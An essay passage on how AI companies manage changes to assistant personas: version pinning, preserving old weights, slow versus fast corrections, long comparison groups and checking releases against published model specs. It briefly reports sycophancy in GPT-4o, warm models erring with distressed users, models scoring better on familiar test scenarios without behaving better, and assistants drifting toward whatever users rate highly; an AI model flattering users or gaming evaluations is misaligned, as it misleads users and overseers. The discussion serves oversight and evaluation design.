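Developers can already avoid many unwanted changes. Digital Matters' *How to Pin AI Model Versions So Your CMS Plugins Keep Working* (2026) explains that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offer both fixed version names and aliases, which can switch to a newer model. A developer who uses a fixed name keeps the same model until the company retires it. People who use a chat app can generally choose only from the models in its menu.

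Access to an old version helps people who want their assistant to stay the same and reduces the pressure on a company to reverse its latest change. In the experiments by De Freitas and colleagues, people who imagined that their companion had turned cold said they would mourn it less if they could go back to the earlier version. But an old version doesn't help users who are bored with it, and it keeps its faults. GPT-4o was more sycophantic than its successors, and the people most eager to keep it were often the most attached to it, so continued access may have exposed them to more flattery than other users got.

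Running several old models at once is expensive, especially if only 0.1% of users choose one. A cheaper compromise is to give a new model the old persona, which would preserve the manner while abilities and safety improve, though it might not satisfy people who are attached to the model itself. A company can also keep an old model without offering it to anyone. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of every model it has deployed for as long as the company exists, except in extreme cases such as a legal order to delete them. This would let Anthropic bring back an old persona years later or compare a new release with the old one.

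### Smaller and slower changes

If users lose more from switching between personas than they gain from the variety, a company should switch less often. Smaller corrections also make overshooting less likely, as in the model of delayed corrections.

The drawback of gradual correction is that mistakes last longer. If each release removes a fifth of the remaining error, about a third is left after five releases. That is tolerable for a mistake in emoji use, but not for an assistant that encourages delusions. The sensible policy is to correct sycophancy and other failures of character at once, and to adjust matters of taste slowly. It would also help to make the two kinds of correction in separate releases, so that developers can tell which one users are reacting to.

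No one has compared slow changes of persona with fast ones in a test, but slow changes might be harder to detect. With 5,000 conversations from each of two models, a company can measure a difference in expressed values to within about 0.04 standard deviations. Suppose each release makes an assistant 0.03 standard deviations more deferential. The company could not reliably detect this by comparing each release with the previous one, but after ten releases the total change would be 0.3 standard deviations, nearly as large as the difference in caution between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. To detect it, the company would also have to compare each release with a fixed older model.

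### Long-run comparison groups

Keeping a group of users on the old persona for several months can correct some of the bias in short release tests. To protect the assistant's character, the company should measure more than whether people enjoy the new persona. It could check how often users act on wrong answers, or how often the assistant corrects users' mistakes. If the new persona still gets higher ratings after six months but the assistant corrects fewer mistakes, user satisfaction is a poor reason to keep it.

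Anthropic suggests interviewing users about their wellbeing, their trust in Claude and the quality of their decisions, and seeing how the answers relate to the values Claude expresses. Interviews alone couldn't establish cause and effect, because people who are doing badly may use an assistant differently. Randomly assigning users to an old or new persona would solve that problem.

The main drawback of a long comparison is the time it takes. A company that releases a model every two months would make three releases during a six-month comparison, so the results could guide later personas but could hardly delay the release of the one being tested. There is also an ethical problem, because a company that suspects one of the personas is harmful has to end the comparison early, even though the most valuable result would have been how harmful that persona is. Long tests of recommendations and adverts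 have revealed effects that short tests missed, but no company has published a long test of a persona.

### Checking a release against the published document

A company that has published its model's intended character can test each release against it. OpenAI's Model Spec Evals do this with scenarios. Anthropic proposes to measure the values a model expresses before and after its release to spot unexpected shifts. These measurements should take fairly little effort, since the company has the conversations and a model does the labelling.

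Such checks need to include situations in which warmth does damage. The warm models in the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues did about as well as the originals on most standard tests, so a company that used only those tests would have missed the problem. It could instead ask each model the same questions neutrally, then as a sad user, then as a sad user with a false belief. Small changes take many questions to detect. A company would need about 6,500 questions for each model to have a good chance of noticing a rise in errors from 20% to 22%, or fewer if both models answered the same ones.

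A bigger difficulty is that the documents leave many cases open. Anthropic gave models more than 300,000 scenarios in which two legitimate values conflict. In one about pricing, Claude Opus 4 strongly favoured fairness while GPT-4.1 stressed profit. If a company's document supports both answers, a new model could move from one to the other and still pass a test based on it. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in OpenAI's Spec have obvious answers, so they don't show what the model should do in difficult cases. They would be unhelpful as tests for the same reason.

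Passing the test also means less if the company trains the model on it. Kutasov and colleagues found that a model can improve on familiar scenarios without behaving better in separate audits. The company should therefore keep at least some of the scenarios from the people who train the model, and ideally an outside organisation would write them. There isn't much experience to draw on. Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026) say in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* that little independent guidance exists even for writing model specs, and they list eight open problems.

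### A character can also be too fixed

These safeguards make sense only if the character is worth keeping. A company may be wrong about that, and users may be the first to notice. Anthropic expects that parts of its constitution will later look misguided, "and perhaps even deeply wrong". It puts safety first among Claude's values partly so that people can correct a model whose values have turned out badly, which would be impossible if nothing could change the model's character.

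Complaints about tone can also reveal a fault in character. Anthropic gives the example that if Claude were taught to always recommend professional help when people discuss their emotions, even when this isn't in their interest, it might come to see itself as caring more about covering itself than about the person. Users would probably find its manner irritating and complain. A company that dismissed their complaints as a matter of taste or a wish for novelty would leave the fault uncorrected.

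A company has to respond to users without letting their ratings decide what the assistant values. One way is to revise its published rules before retraining the model. If people object that an assistant lectures them, the company can consider whether they are right and, if so, publish a revised rule with its reasons, then train the model to follow it. Publishing the rule lets outsiders argue with it, which they can't do when the company changes the weight of a reward signal they have never heard of. Constantin reports that OpenAI has asked the public where they disagree with the balance in its new Spec. The responses are a better source of reasons than thumbs-down ratings.

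Checking each release against a document that describes the assistant's intended character works only if the company trains the model to match the document. OpenAI usually writes its Spec to describe behaviour zero to three months ahead of its current models. But it also says that when training produces behaviour that conflicts with the Spec, it may adjust either one. Adjusting the Spec is reasonable when the model's behaviour is better than the rule. However, a company could also let its assistant drift towards whatever users rated highly and then rewrite the intended character to match, and the assistant would still pass every release check.

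In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, Mowshowitz proposes that Anthropic commit to consulting Amanda Askell, the constitution's main author, and the latest Claude Opus model about any change to the document, and to saying so publicly if it overrides either of them. This safeguard would take little effort, but it wouldn't prevent a bad change. A model trained to please its users might also approve of a constitution that asked it to please them more, so its approval would be weaker evidence if its values had already drifted.
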